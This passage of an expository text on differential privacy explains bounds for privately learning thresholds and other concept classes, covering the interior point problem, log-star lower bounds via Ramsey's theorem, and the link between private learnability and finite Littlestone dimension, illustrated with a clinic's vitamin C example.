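At ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−9), the cut-off is about 42. If Ruth is the only patient with scurvy in the sample, the test releases her level, 83, with a probability below one in a billion. If another patient with scurvy, whose level is 60, replaces her, the test cannot release 83.

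In the realizable case, only the true level has a count above zero, so its lead over the other levels grows with the sample size. On the order of ln(1/(βδ))/(αε) examples are enough, however long the scale is. For an error of 10 percent, β = 0.05 and the same ε and δ, about 650 patients are enough. The exponential mechanism, run over all point functions, needs about 780 patients for 40-bit inputs and about 70,500 for 4,000-bit inputs.

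### Finding a winner among intervals

This test fails if we apply it directly to thresholds. In the scurvy sample, 38 cut-offs fit all eight patients, so the lead is 0. Beimel and colleagues obtain a clear winner by comparing intervals instead of cut-offs.

Suppose the learner knows a length J such that some interval of length J contains many patients with scurvy and many healthy ones, while no interval half as long does. It divides the scale into intervals of length 2J, then makes a second division with the boundaries shifted by J. In at least one of the two divisions, a single interval contains the whole interval of length J. No other interval in that division contains both kinds of patients, because the true cut-off lies in only one interval. The mixed interval therefore scores far higher than the others, and the stability test can release it. The learner cuts it into four equal parts,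 none of which contains many patients of both kinds. At least one of the parts' edges is then a good cut-off, and the exponential mechanism can find it among so few candidates.

The learner still has to find J privately. It considers only powers of 2, which leaves about log T candidates. Choosing among them is again a search along an ordered scale, so the learner calls itself on this shorter scale, then on one of length about log log T, and so on. The recursion has about log* T levels, where log* T ("log-star of T") is the number of times we must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from T, before the result is 1 or less. For example, log* 16 = 3, because the successive logarithms are 4, 2 and 1. The logarithm of 65,536 is 16, so log* 65,536 = 4, and log-star of 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits, is 5.

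The number of examples this learner needs grows roughly like 8^(log* T). For very large T, this is far below the log T that pure privacy requires.

### The interior point problem

Bun and colleagues improved the bound by studying a simpler problem without labels. Given n values from 1 to T, an algorithm must output an interior point, meaning any number from the smallest value to the largest, inclusive. The point doesn't have to be one of the values. The algorithm must succeed with probability at least 1 − β on every list of n values.

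Without privacy this is easy, since any value on the list will do. But releasing the minimum, maximum or median reveals some patient's exact level. The average is also an interior point and usually matches nobody's level, but changing one record can move it by up to (T − 1)/n. When the values are close together, adding enough noise to hide such a change usually moves the result outside their range. For example, if all n patients have level 83, then 83 is the only correct answer.

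An algorithm that finds interior points can also be used to learn thresholds. A threshold function assigns the label 1 to levels up to its cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the learner lists the highest levels among the patients with scurvy and equally many of the lowest levels among the healthy ones, then runs the algorithm to find an interior point of this list. With two patients from each group, the list for the scurvy sample is 57, 83, 121 and 153. Any cut-off from 57 to 153 mislabels at most two of the eight patients. In a large sample, the learner uses only a small share of the patients from each group, so the error is small. Replacing one patient changes at most two values on the list, which roughly doubles ε and δ. If one group is too small to supply its half of the list, a classifier that gives everyone the same label is accurate enough.

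Conversely, a proper threshold learner can find an interior point. We sort the values, label the lower half 1 and the upper half 0, and run the learner on random draws from this labelled list. A cut-off below the smallest value or above the largest mislabels half the list, so an accurate learner returns an interior point. Bun and colleagues conclude that, up to constant factors, proper learning with error α takes 1/α times as many examples as finding an interior point. They prove a similar equivalence for publishing the share of patients at or below each level, for all levels at once.

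### Shrinking the scale with pairs

The algorithm of Bun and colleagues writes every value as a string of bits. With eight bits, 57 is 00111001, 83 is 01010011, 121 is 01111001 and 153 is 10011001. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It sets aside some of the largest values and pairs the others at random.
2. For each pair, it notes how many leading bits the two values share. If it pairs 83 with 121 and 57 with 153, the lengths are 2 and 0.
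3. It calls itself on the list of lengths, which lie on a scale of only about log T numbers, and obtains an interior point z. Suppose z = 1.
4. It looks for a string of z + 1 bits with which many values begin, and releases one using a variant of the stability test. Here that string is 01, which begins both 83 and 121.
5. It completes the string with 0s to get one candidate and with 1s to get another, here 64 and 127.
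6. It counts the values at or above the upper candidate and adds noise. If the noisy count is high enough, it publishes the upper candidate, and otherwise the lower one.

At least one of the two candidates is an interior point. Some value begins with the released string, so it lies between the candidates. Some pair of values shares at most z leading bits, so they cannot both begin with the released string, which has z + 1 bits. At least one of them therefore lies outside the range from 64 to 127. If that value is below 64, then 64 is an interior point, and if it is above 127, then 127 is.

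Step 4 needs a string that many values share. If two values share their first z bits, every value between them does too. Because the values are paired at random, it is very unlikely that many pairs are near neighbours, so at least one of the pairs that share z bits has many values between its members.

Each value belongs to only one pair, so replacing a patient changes at most one length, and the recursive call receives neighbouring lists. Steps 4 and 6 also use the data directly, and each uses part of the privacy allowance. These two steps run at each of the log* T levels, so each run may use only about ε/(2 log* T) and δ/(2 log* T).

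The cost in examples is higher, because every level turns two values into one length and so halves the list. After log* T levels, the list must still be long enough for the stability test. Bun and colleagues prove that

n ≥ (18,500/ε) · 2^(log* T) · log* T · ln(4 log* T/(βεδ))

values are enough. They considered using each value in two pairs, so that the list would shrink by only a few values per level. But if the algorithm reshuffles at every level, as its accuracy proof requires, one patient can then affect two lengths at the next level, four at the one after, and so on.

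### Shrinking the scale with a path

*Privately Learning Thresholds* (Kaplan, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) avoided the halving by comparing all the values with a single path. The path starts with the whole scale and repeatedly moves to the lower or upper half of the current range. The algorithm replaces each value with the step at which it leaves the path. In a simplified version from *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), the path always moves to the half with more values. On a scale from 0 to 255, most of the eight scurvy levels are in the lower half, so the path moves there first, and 153, 176 and 182 leave at step 1. The path then moves to the range from 0 to 63, so 83 and 121 leave at step 2, and 57 leaves at step 3.

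There are again about log T possible step numbers, and an interior point of the steps leads back to one of the original values, as a prefix length did. The path depends heavily on the data, so the algorithm never publishes it. But as long as neighbouring samples lead to the same path, replacing one patient changes only one step number. Neighbouring samples can lead to different paths where the two halves contain almost equally many values. If both halves still contain many values, the boundary between them is a good answer, and a separate private procedure finds it. If few values remain, the algorithm leaves them out of the recursive call.

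Each level now removes a fixed number of values, about 1/ε′ times a factor that depends on δ, where ε′ is the privacy parameter for that level. By a general composition theorem, k private steps with parameter ε′ have a combined parameter of only about √k·ε′, up to a factor that depends on δ. The algorithm can therefore set ε′ to about ε/√(log* T). It then removes about √(log* T)/ε values at each of log* T levels, for a total of about (log* T)^1.5/ε.

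### Why the levels need not share the privacy allowance

Cohen and colleagues removed the extra factor √(log* T). They observed that each level of the recursion cuts three slices from the data: the smallest values, the largest values and the last values on the path. Later levels don't use these values, so it seems unnecessary to count a privacy loss for every patient at every level.

This reasoning has a gap because one patient can affect many slices. If we cut the list 1, 2, …, 9 into slices of three, we get {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. If we first delete the 1, we get {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {8, 9}, so every slice changes.

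Random slice sizes can stop this chain reaction. If the first slice has three values on the full list and two on the shortened one, all later slices agree. Cohen and colleagues match the random sizes on the two lists so that each affected slice has at least a 1/6 chance of being the last one. Except with a probability of about δ, the change therefore affects only on the order of ln(1/δ) slices, however many there are. Each level can then use a parameter of about ε/ln(1/δ), whatever the value of log* T. The result is a proper threshold learner for the realizable case that needs

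n = O(log* T · ln²(log* T/(βδ)) / (αε))

examples. In the agnostic setting, the bound has an additional term of order ln(1/β)/(α²ε).

### A lower bound for proper learners

Bun and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can do much better. For ε below 1/4 and δ at most 1/(50n²), finding an interior point with probability 3/4 requires on the order of log* T values. The result needs some limit on δ, because an algorithm that publishes a random record has δ = 1/n and always outputs an interior point, even on an infinite scale.

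The proof constructs lists in which a private algorithm cannot reliably find an interior point, starting with a list of one value that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only interior point of this list is the value itself, so the algorithm has to guess one person's record. The bound on the informed adversary limits the algorithm's chance of guessing correctly to well below 3/4.

Suppose no private algorithm can solve the problem for certain random lists x₁, …, xₙ on a short scale. From each list we construct n + 1 values on a far longer scale. The first value, y₀, is a random string of digits. Each other value yᵢ copies the first xᵢ digits of y₀ and continues with random digits. For instance, if the short list is 2 and 3 and y₀ is 7391, then y₁ might be 7348 and y₂ might be 7395.

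Suppose a private algorithm could find an interior point y of the new list. We could then count the leading digits y shares with y₀. All the values begin with 73, so every number between them does too, and the count is at least 2. For the count to exceed 3, y would have to match the fourth digit of y₀. That digit is random and appears in no other record, so a private algorithm can hardly do better than guess it, and in base b it succeeds with probability at most e^ε/b + δ. The count therefore almost always lies between 2 and 3, which makes it an interior point of the short list. The count is also private, because replacing one xᵢ changes only yᵢ. But we assumed that no private algorithm could find an interior point of the short list, so none can find one for the new list either.

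Each additional value extends the impossibility from a scale of length s to one of length b^s. With n values, the length of the scale is roughly a tower of n exponentials, so n must grow with log* T. This construction came before the pairing algorithm, which in a sense reverses it. The values in each list must be random but dependent on one another, because if they were drawn independently from one known distribution, an algorithm could output that distribution's median without using the data.

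Because of the equivalence, the bound applies to every proper threshold learner. Alon and colleagues later proved a bound of the same order for improper learners.

### A 64-bit scale and an infinite one

The table compares how the bounds grow with T, ignoring constants, slower-growing factors and all other parameters.

| Result | Growth with T | Value at T = 2^64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism, pure privacy | log T | 64 |
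| Beimel and colleagues | 8^(log* T) | 32,768 |
| Bun and colleagues | 2^(log* T) | 32 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | (log* T)^1.5 | 11.2 |
| Cohen and colleagues | log* T | 5 |
| Lower bound for proper learners | log* T | 5 |

For 64-bit numbers, the factors omitted from the table matter more than those in it. At ε = 1, β = 0.05 and δ = 10^(−9), the formula of Bun and colleagues requires 79 million values to find an interior point. The exponential mechanism needs only 190, with δ = 0, if it scores each candidate by the number of values at or below it or the number at or above it, whichever is smaller. By these guarantees, the pairing algorithm needs fewer values than the exponential mechanism only if a level takes more than about 69 million bits to write down. The formula includes a constant of 18,500, which was not optimized in the proof, but the later bound of Cohen and colleagues is also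 large. For α = 0.1, their expression is about 32,000 before its constant factor, whereas the exponential mechanism learns a 64-bit threshold from about 1,200 examples.

The lower bound matters little here either. Bun and colleagues note that for reasonable parameters, the ln(1/δ) in the upper bound is larger than log* T.

On an infinite scale, such as all real numbers between 0 and 1, the lower bound rules out proper private learning, because for any n the scale contains finite sets of levels so large that n examples are too few. Computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so this case never arises for a clinic that measures vitamin C.

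Bun and colleagues show that an even easier task is impossible on the set of all whole numbers. No private algorithm can, for every list of n values, name a number that is at least as large as the smallest value with probability 2/3. On a bounded scale, an algorithm could always name the top of the scale. The whole numbers have no top, and for each private algorithm there is some function F such that the output rarely reaches F(M) when M is the largest value in the list. If the values all came from the levels 1, F(1), F(F(1)) and so on, an algorithm that succeeded at the task could therefore be used to find interior points, which is impossible to do privately once there are enough levels.

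### Beyond one dimension

Earlier private learners for linear classifiers on m measurements chose the coefficients one at a time, using a general method for scores that rise to a peak and then fall. When each measurement has T possible values, these learners needed about m^2.5 · 2^(log* T) examples. Cohen and colleagues proved that any private method that works for all such scores must have an error of at least about 2^(log* T).

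*Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Nissim, Tsfadia and Yan, 2025) avoids this obstacle by splitting the sample into random blocks, finding the best coefficient for each block without privacy, and then privately choosing an interior point of these coefficients. If the blocks are large enough, each block's coefficient also scores well on the whole sample. Since the score has a single peak, every number between two good coefficients is also good. This method reduced the dependence on T to log* T but raised the dependence on m to m^5.5. Another group had claimed a differentially private algorithm that needed about m · log* T examples, but Nissim and colleagues showed that it was not differentially private.

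*Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, October 2026) lowered the bound to about m^2.5 · log* T/(εα). A coefficient chosen privately is only approximately right, so it may leave no classifier that fits every example. The learner therefore relabels a few examples after each choice so that some classifier fits again. This lets it use smaller blocks and directly maximize the number of correct labels. For ten measurements, the factor that depends on m falls from about 316,000 to 316. Proper learners need at least on the order of m · log* T examples, so a gap of a factor of about m^1.5 remains.

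*Private List Learnability vs. Online List Learnability* (2025) applies the lower bound for the interior point problem to learners that may give several possible labels for each input.

Nissim and colleagues' work also implies that about log* T examples suffice for every class of VC dimension 1 on T inputs, because any such class fits into the linear classifiers with three measurements. In November 2026, Stemmer and Tsfadia showed that for some classes of VC dimension 2, a private learner needs at least on the order of d log d examples. This rules out a similar bound for all classes, with log* d in place of log* T and a factor that depends only on v, which several researchers had hoped for.

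## Why classes of infinite Littlestone dimension cannot be learned privately

The log* T lower bound in the previous section covers only proper learners, which must publish a cut-off. Improper learners sometimes need far fewer examples, as they do for point functions under pure privacy. Bun and colleagues asked whether improper learners could also learn thresholds privately with a number of examples that does not depend on T. Feldman and Xiao asked more generally whether the number of examples a private learner needs depends only on the VC dimension, as it does without privacy.

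Alon and colleagues showed in 2018 that the answer to both questions is no. Their theorem covers every learner, proper or improper, that learns the threshold functions on T points with error α = 1/16 and failure probability β = 1/16. If the learner is (ε, δ)-differentially private with ε = 0.1 and δ at most a small constant times 1/(n² log n), then

n = Ω(log* T).

On an infinite scale, such as the real numbers or the whole numbers, private learning is therefore impossible for improper learners too.

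The exact values of α, β and ε matter little. A learner with a smaller error also satisfies the conditions. A clinic that accepts ε = 1 could run its learner on a random twentieth of a larger sample, which lowers ε to about 0.08. The bound therefore still holds up to a constant factor. However, some limit on δ is necessary, as in the bound for proper learners.

### What to look for in an arbitrary classifier

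To prove this, we take an arbitrary accurate learner and look for a training example that its output reveals. If the learner is proper, we can look at the cut-off it publishes. An improper learner's classifier may switch between 0 and 1 many times, so it may have no single cut-off. Alon and colleagues therefore study the average prediction. For a sample S and an input x, let A_S(x) be the probability that the learner, when run on S, publishes a classifier that labels x as 1. This probability is defined for every learner, including improper ones.

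Liu and Tang (2026) point out in *Private and Online Learnability are Equivalent* that no single population is hard for all private learners. A designer who knew the distribution of the inputs could choose a few dozen cut-offs spread evenly over the population and use the exponential mechanism to pick one, and the number of examples needed would not depend on T. The proof therefore starts from the learner and builds samples that are hard for that particular learner.

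The argument also requires a learner that is accurate on its own sample whenever some threshold function fits that sample, whereas a PAC learner only has to be accurate on fresh examples. Bun and colleagues had already shown how to convert a PAC learner into one that meets this requirement. We treat a list of 9n examples as a population, draw n examples from it at random with replacement, and run the PAC learner on them. Low error on this population means few mistakes on the list. The conversion does not weaken privacy, because we draw each record an average of only 1/9 times, which more than offsets the runs in which we draw it repeatedly. The factor of 9 does not change the order of the bound, so from here on n is the number of examples that the converted learner receives.

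### Ramsey's theorem and a uniform set of points

A learner may treat different parts of the scale differently, for example by choosing round numbers as cut-offs more often. By Ramsey's theorem, every such learner behaves uniformly on some set of points.

The best-known case of the theorem concerns six people, any two of whom are either friends or strangers. Among the six there are always three who are all friends or three who are all strangers. Any one of them, say Ann, has at least three friends or at least three strangers among the other five. If Ben, Cleo and Dan are her friends, then either two of them are friends with each other and form a group of three friends with Ann, or all three are strangers to one another. The other case works the same way. Five people are not enough, because they could sit at a round table with each person friends only with the two people next to them.

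The general theorem replaces pairs with groups of t points, and the two relations with any number q of colours. Each group has one of these colours. For any s, if there are enough points, we can find s of them such that every group of t points chosen from those s has the same colour.

In the rest of this section, threshold functions again give label 0 up to the cut-off and label 1 above it. The proof uses balanced samples, which consist of n different points (n is even), the lower half with label 0 and the upper half with label 1. The points alone then determine the sample. A set of points is homogeneous for the learner if there are numbers p₀, p₁, …, pₙ such that, for every balanced sample from the set and every other point x in the set,

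|A_S(x) − pᵢ| ≤ 1/(100n),

where i is the number of training points below x. On such a set, the average prediction depends almost entirely on the order of the points and hardly at all on their values.

For example, consider a learner that puts its cut-off halfway between the highest level with label 0 and the lowest level with label 1. If these levels are 2 and 16, the cut-off is 9. An input of 8 then gets label 0 and an input of 10 gets label 1, although the same training points lie below both, so the whole scale is not homogeneous. The set of powers of 2 is homogeneous. Every power of 2 between 2 and 16 is at most 8 and gets label 0, and the same is true of the powers of 2 between any other two. On this set, the midpoint rule assigns label 1 to an input only if more than half of the training points lie below it. However, a scale with T levels contains only about log T powers of 2.

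Alon and colleagues obtain a homogeneous set for any learner by colouring groups of n + 1 points. For each point in a group, they leave that point out, turn the other n into a balanced sample, and compute the probability that the learner labels the omitted point 1, rounded to a multiple of 1/(100n). The list of these n + 1 rounded probabilities is the group's colour. By Ramsey's theorem, there is a large set in which all groups have the same colour. In this set, the probability that the learner labels an omitted point 1 depends, up to rounding, only on how many training points lie below it.

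The scale must be enormous for this to work. With n = 2 there are 201³ colours, or about eight million. The version of Ramsey's theorem used in the proof, due to Erdős and Rado, then guarantees a homogeneous set of ten points only if T is at least 2^(2^x), where x is about 5.6 billion. Each additional training example adds another exponential. In general, the homogeneous set has at least

log^(n)(T) / 2^(O(n log n))

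points, where log^(n) means taking the logarithm n times. This part of the proof uses neither accuracy nor privacy, so every learning algorithm has such a set. Bun had used a similar argument in 2016 to prove a weaker bound for proper learners.

### Accuracy forces a jump

Take a balanced sample whose points are spread out over the homogeneous set. With probability at least 15/16, the learner mislabels at most 1/16 of the sample, so the expected share of mistakes is at most 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. Each half of the sample contains half the points, so the expected share of mistakes within either half is at most 1/4. Therefore some training point in the upper half gets label 1 with probability at least 3/4, and some training point in the lower half gets label 1 with probability at most 1/4.

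The numbers pᵢ apply only to inputs outside the sample, so we replace the upper of these two training points with the next point in the set, keeping the same label. This leaves its old position outside the sample. Because the new sample is a neighbour of the old one, the average prediction at that position is still at least (3/4 − δ)e^(−0.1), which is more than 2/3. By the same argument, the average prediction at the lower training point's position is below 1/3.

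The list p₀, …, pₙ therefore rises from about 1/3 or less to about 2/3 or more in at most n steps. At least one step must satisfy

pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ ≥ 1/(4n).

The average prediction thus jumps at the position of the i-th training point. Under the largest-positive rule, it jumps once, by 1. A private learner can make its jumps much smaller but cannot avoid them.

### Moving one patient along a gap

To find out how much this jump reveals, we place the training points below the i-th one at the bottom of the homogeneous set and those above it at the top, leaving a long gap in which the i-th point can be anywhere. Let S_j be the sample in which it is at position j. Any two of these samples differ in only one example, so privacy requires the learner's output distributions on them to be close. But each distribution also reveals j, because after training on S_j the average prediction is at most r − 1/(10n)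 at inputs below j and at least r + 1/(10n) at inputs above j, where r is the midpoint between pᵢ₋₁ and pᵢ.

A large jump would by itself violate privacy. Suppose an input x lies between two possible positions of the i-th point. The average prediction at x is about pᵢ on the sample with the point in one position and about pᵢ₋₁ on the sample with it in the other, so privacy requires pᵢ to be at most about e^0.1 · pᵢ₋₁ + δ. Going from 1/3 to 2/3 takes at least seven such jumps, which means a handful of examples is never enough. But with a thousand examples, the learner can make every jump so small that no single input distinguishes the two samples, so the proof has to combine evidence from many inputs.

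### How many positions privacy allows

Detecting a jump of order 1/n takes many classifiers trained on the same sample, because one gives almost no information about it. Suppose someone runs the learner D times on S_j, with fresh randomness each time, and records the share of the D classifiers that give label 1 to the input in the middle of the gap. If this share is above r, the training point probably lies below the middle, and otherwise above it. The search then continues in that half of the gap. After s steps, it has picked one of 2^s candidate positions.

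By Hoeffding's inequality, each step fails with probability at most e^(−2D/(100n²)). With D = 100n² ln s, this bound is 1/s², so all s steps succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/s, which is at least 2/3.

Now consider what privacy says about the D runs together. The privacy parameters add up, so replacing one example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^(0.1D) and a further δD. If the search finds position i with probability 2/3 when the training point is there, it must also return i with probability at least

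e^(−0.1D) · (2/3 − δD) ≥ ½ e^(−0.1D)

when the training point is anywhere else in the gap. This holds for all 2^s candidate positions. The search returns only one of them, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

2^s · ½ e^(−0.1D) ≤ 1.

Since D grows only with the logarithm of s, this inequality fails once s exceeds n² by more than logarithmic factors. The homogeneous set can therefore have at most 2^(Õ(n²)) points, where the tilde means that those factors are omitted. The theorem's limit on δ keeps δD below 1/6.

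The argument resembles the packing argument for pure privacy, which compared samples that differed in all n examples, so group privacy multiplied ε by n. In this argument the samples differ in only one example, and ε is multiplied by D because the learner is run D times. Nobody can carry out this search in practice, because the clinic publishes only one classifier, and for n = 1,000 the search would need nearly two billion trained on the same patients. The argument still proves the theorem, because a learner that satisfies the privacy definition for one run must satisfy the weaker bound for D runs.

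### Where the log-star comes from

The homogeneous set has at least log^(n)(T)/2^(O(n log n)) points and at most 2^(Õ(n²)). Together these bounds give

log^(n)(T) ≤ 2^(Õ(n²)).

On the left we have already taken n logarithms of T. Another log* n, plus a constant number, reduce the right-hand side to 1 or less. Therefore

log* T ≤ n + log* n + O(1),

which means that n must be at least of order log* T.

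This bound is weak almost entirely because of Ramsey's theorem, which takes a logarithm for every training example. If the learner's predictions depend only on the order of the points, the whole scale is already homogeneous, and the counting argument alone shows that n must be at least of order √(log T)/log log T. A private learner that needs only about log* T examples must therefore use the actual values of the levels, as the algorithms in the previous section do when they compare leading bits or repeatedly halve the scale.

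### Thresholds inside other classes

The theorem extends to other classes through a result from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. Saharon Shelah proved in 1978 that two measures of a logical theory's complexity are either both finite or both infinite. Chase and Freitag noticed in 2018 that one of them, the 2-rank, is the same as the Littlestone dimension. The other is the length of the longest ordering the theory can express, which for a concept class means the number of thresholds it contains. Hodges gave a quantitative version, in which every class of Littlestone dimension d contains at least ⌊log d⌋ thresholds.

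Alon and colleagues give a proof that needs no logic. It starts with a fact about trees. If we colour every branching point of a complete tree of depth 2m − 1 red or blue, the tree contains a complete subtree of depth m whose branching points all have the same colour. (A subtree may skip levels, but it has to keep left and right branches apart.)

We now take a tree that the class shatters and any function h in the class, and colour each branching point red if h gives its input label 1 and blue if h gives it label 0. Suppose this produces a red subtree, and let x₀ be the input at its root. We keep h and x₀, move to the branch below x₀ on which x₀ has label 0, and consider only functions that agree with this label. These functions all differ from h at x₀, and h gives label 1 to every remaining input. So h behaves like a threshold function with its cut-off below all these inputs, and the other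 functions have their cut-offs above x₀. If the subtree is blue, the same step with the labels exchanged gives a threshold function at the other end.

We repeat the step on the remaining tree. Each round yields one more threshold function and roughly halves the depth, so a tree of depth d allows about log d rounds. For instance, a class with a tree of depth 1,023 contains 11 functions that behave like threshold functions on 10 inputs.

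A private learner for the class must also succeed on populations that contain only these inputs, with labels from one of these functions. It is then a private threshold learner on about log d points, so it needs on the order of log*(log d) examples. Taking one logarithm lowers log* by just 1, and the bound for every class is

n = Ω(log* d).

The theorem for improper learners is essential here because a proper learner for the class can be an improper learner for the thresholds inside it. Such a learner outputs only functions from the class, but most of those functions may not be threshold functions on the selected inputs.

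If the Littlestone dimension d is infinite, the class contains arbitrarily many thresholds, so no number of examples is enough to learn it privately. *Private and Online Learnability Are Equivalent* (Alon, Bun and colleagues, 2022) combines this result with its converse, that every class of finite Littlestone dimension has a private learner.

### Half-planes

Suppose a clinic predicts heart attacks from age and blood pressure by drawing a line through the plane and giving label 1 to everyone on one side. The class of half-planes has VC dimension 3, so an ordinary learner needs only a modest number of patients, however precisely the clinic measures age and blood pressure.

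The class nevertheless contains infinitely many thresholds. For positive integers i and j, the half-plane to the right of the vertical line at i − ½ gives label 1 to the point (j, 0) exactly when j is at least i. So no private learner exists for half-planes if age and blood pressure can be any real numbers. This holds even if the clinic's real patients vary in both measurements, because a PAC learner has to work for every population, including one in which everybody has the same age. The same is true of linear classifiers that use more measurements.

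The obstacle to learning half-planes or thresholds privately is that the learner has to place a boundary in an ordering that can be arbitrarily fine. Having infinitely many functions is not enough to prevent private learning. There are also infinitely many point functions on the real line, but their Littlestone dimension is 1, and the stability test from the previous section learns them privately.

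### Classes with large trees but few thresholds

Some learning problems have too few thresholds for the theorem to apply. One example is learning partial functions, which leave some inputs without a label. The learner then only has to handle populations in which the true function labels everyone. In one such class, an infinite tree has a different input at each branching point, and each function labels only the inputs on one path down to some depth. An adversary can force any number of mistakes by walking down the tree, so d is infinite, but the class never contains more than two thresholds. A similar problem arises for functions with infinitely many possible labels.

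Fioravanti, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'*, proved the Ω(log* d) bound for all these cases by working with the tree directly. They had to adapt Ramsey's theorem, because there may be no subtree in which all pairs have the same colour. For example, if we colour a pair of branching points red when one lies in the left branch below the other and blue when it lies in the right branch, every complete subtree with at least two levels of branching points contains both colours. But there is always a large subtree in which the colour of a group of points on a path depends only on the pattern of left and right turns between them. On this subtree, the learner's predictions depend only on the relative positions of the input and the training points.

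In the second half of their proof, Fioravanti and colleagues use the learner to find an interior point of a list, a task that Bun and colleagues had shown requires on the order of log* T values. The values in the list become depths in the tree. We choose a random path, place a training example on it at each of these depths, and run the learner. An accurate learner's predictions have to follow the path for a while, but the learner has no information about the random turns below its deepest example. In the simplest case, the depth at which its predictions leave the path is very likely an interior point of the list. Fioravanti and colleagues left open whether finite Littlestone dimension also suffices for private learning in these more general settings.

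### Finite scales and data with a margin

Every class that a computer can represent is finite, and the exponential mechanism learns any finite class privately. The distinction between finite and infinite d therefore does not show how much harder privacy makes learning these classes, which is the question Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) ask in *Invited Open Problem*. For thresholds, the bound is as small at realistic sizes as the one for proper learners. If T is about 10^80, the number of atoms in the observable universe, log* T is only 5, whereas the ordinary threshold learner's guarantee requires 56 examples for α = β = 1/16.

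For other finite classes, log* d can be far below the true cost, as it is for the classes that Stemmer and Tsfadia constructed.

The impossibility result also depends on allowing people's levels to be arbitrarily close to the true cut-off. Alon and colleagues note that linear classifiers can be learned privately if the data have a large margin, meaning that typical points lie well away from the boundary. For example, if the true cut-off is between 0 and 1 and nobody's level is within 0.01 of it, one of 50 evenly spaced cut-offs labels everyone correctly. The exponential mechanism can choose among these 50 even though the scale has infinitely many points.

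## Why finite Littlestone dimension is enough

Alon and colleagues showed that a class of infinite Littlestone dimension has no private learner, but left open whether every class of finite Littlestone dimension has one. Private learners existed for point functions, lines on a grid and thresholds on a finite scale, but each relied on the structure of its class. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, gave a construction that works for all classes of finite Littlestone dimension d. Their (ε, δ)-differentially private PAC learner needs

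n = O((2^(Õ(2^d)) + ln(1/(βδ))) / (αε))

examples. The bound depends on the class only through d, so it also covers infinite classes. Together with the impossibility result, it gives an equivalence: a class is learnable under approximate privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

The Littlestone dimension d is defined through online learning, a prediction game against an adversary, and a class can also be learned online exactly when d is finite. The classes that can be learned privately from random examples are therefore the same ones that can be learned online without privacy.

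Bun, Livni and Moran note that many infinite classes have finite Littlestone dimension, including those defined by polynomial equations of bounded degree, but that classes defined by polynomial inequalities can have infinite dimension. For example, one class consists of the functions that give label 1 to the points on one circle in the plane and 0 to all other points. A learner that predicts 0 on each new point until it has seen three points with label 1 makes at most three mistakes, because those three points determine the circle. If the functions also give label 1 to the points inside the circle, the class contains arbitrarily many thresholds and has no private learner.

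Although the same classes are learnable online and privately, the two tasks can differ in difficulty. For thresholds on 2^d points, an adversary can force an online learner to make d mistakes, but a private learner needs only about log* d examples.

### Global stability

The proof uses a property called global stability. A learner A is globally stable with frequency η on a population if some hypothesis h satisfies

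Pr[A(S) = h] ≥ η,

where S is a fresh random sample of n examples. The property is called global because the whole sample changes between runs, whereas differential privacy compares samples that differ in one example.

The largest-positive rule lacks this property when vitamin C levels vary continuously. It publishes one patient's exact level as the cut-off, so one clinic might get 83.417 and another 83.902. Both classifiers may be accurate, but they are almost never identical. An output can recur only when nobody in the sample has scurvy. If 20 percent of the population has the disease, the probability that a sample of 30 patients contains no cases is only about 0.1 percent.

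By contrast, the simple learner for point functions is very stable. On any population it has only two possible outputs, the true point function and the function that labels everything 0, so one of them has a frequency of at least 1/2. Yet this learner's output revealed Ruth's level, so global stability does not by itself provide privacy.

If a learner always fits its sample, any hypothesis that it returns often must be accurate. Suppose h has error a. It fits n random examples with probability (1 − a)^n, which is at most e^(−an). The learner returns h only when h fits, so η ≤ e^(−an), and therefore

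a ≤ ln(1/η)/n.

With η = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.0046. The argument does not use the size of the class or its VC dimension.

### From few mistakes to a repeated output

To build a globally stable learner, Bun, Livni and Moran start with Littlestone's online learner, which makes at most d mistakes. They feed it n random examples one at a time. The rule it would use for its next prediction assigns a label to every input, so that rule is a hypothesis. The learner makes between 0 and d mistakes, so for some i in this range, it makes exactly i mistakes with probability at least 1/(d + 1).

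The easy case is i = d. After d mistakes, the learner's hypothesis must be the true function c. Otherwise, an input on which the two differ would cause another mistake, exceeding the bound of d. The learner therefore returns c with probability at least 1/(d + 1).

However, random examples are usually easier than an adversary's and may not force so many mistakes. Suppose i = d − 1, and consider two independent runs that each made d − 1 mistakes. The probability that they return the same hypothesis is at most the probability that one such run returns the most common hypothesis. So if the two runs agree with probability at least 1/4, some hypothesis is returned by such a run with probability at least 1/4.

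If they agree less often, we use their disagreement to force the missing mistake. Suppose one run predicts scurvy for levels up to 90 and the other for levels up to 110. They disagree at level 100. We toss a coin to choose a label for 100, and give this invented example to the run that predicted the opposite label, which then makes its d-th mistake. We have to guess the label because the sample may contain nobody with level 100. But the guess is right half of the time, and then the run has made d mistakes on examples that c labels correctly, so it returns c. The probability of this is at least

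(1/(d + 1))² · 3/4 · 1/2,

or 2.3 percent for d = 3. The three factors are the chances that both runs make d − 1 mistakes, that they then disagree, and that the coin gives the true label.

If the random examples force even fewer mistakes, we need more invented examples, and the construction becomes a knockout tournament. In each contest, two runs that disagree produce an example, and the run that mispredicts it goes on to the next round, where it reads n fresh random examples before meeting another run with the same number of forced mistakes. If two runs agree, we discard both and draw new ones. Frequent agreement is not a problem, because some hypothesis then already appears often in that round.

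Suppose no hypothesis appears often in any round before round d. A winner of round k then comes from a tournament with 2^k runs and 2^k − 1 contests. If every coin toss gave the true label, the winner of round d has made d mistakes on correctly labelled examples, so it returns c. The probability of this is about

2^(−(2^d − 1)),

which is 1/128 for d = 3 and less than one in two billion for d = 5. The proof requires correct guesses in both halves of the tournament, because the run that errs on the next invented example may be the one with false labels in its history.

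Bun, Livni and Moran conclude that in some round k ≤ d, one hypothesis has a frequency of at least 2^(−2^(d+2)). The learner does not know which round this is, so it chooses k at random from 0 to d, which lowers the frequency by a factor of d + 1.

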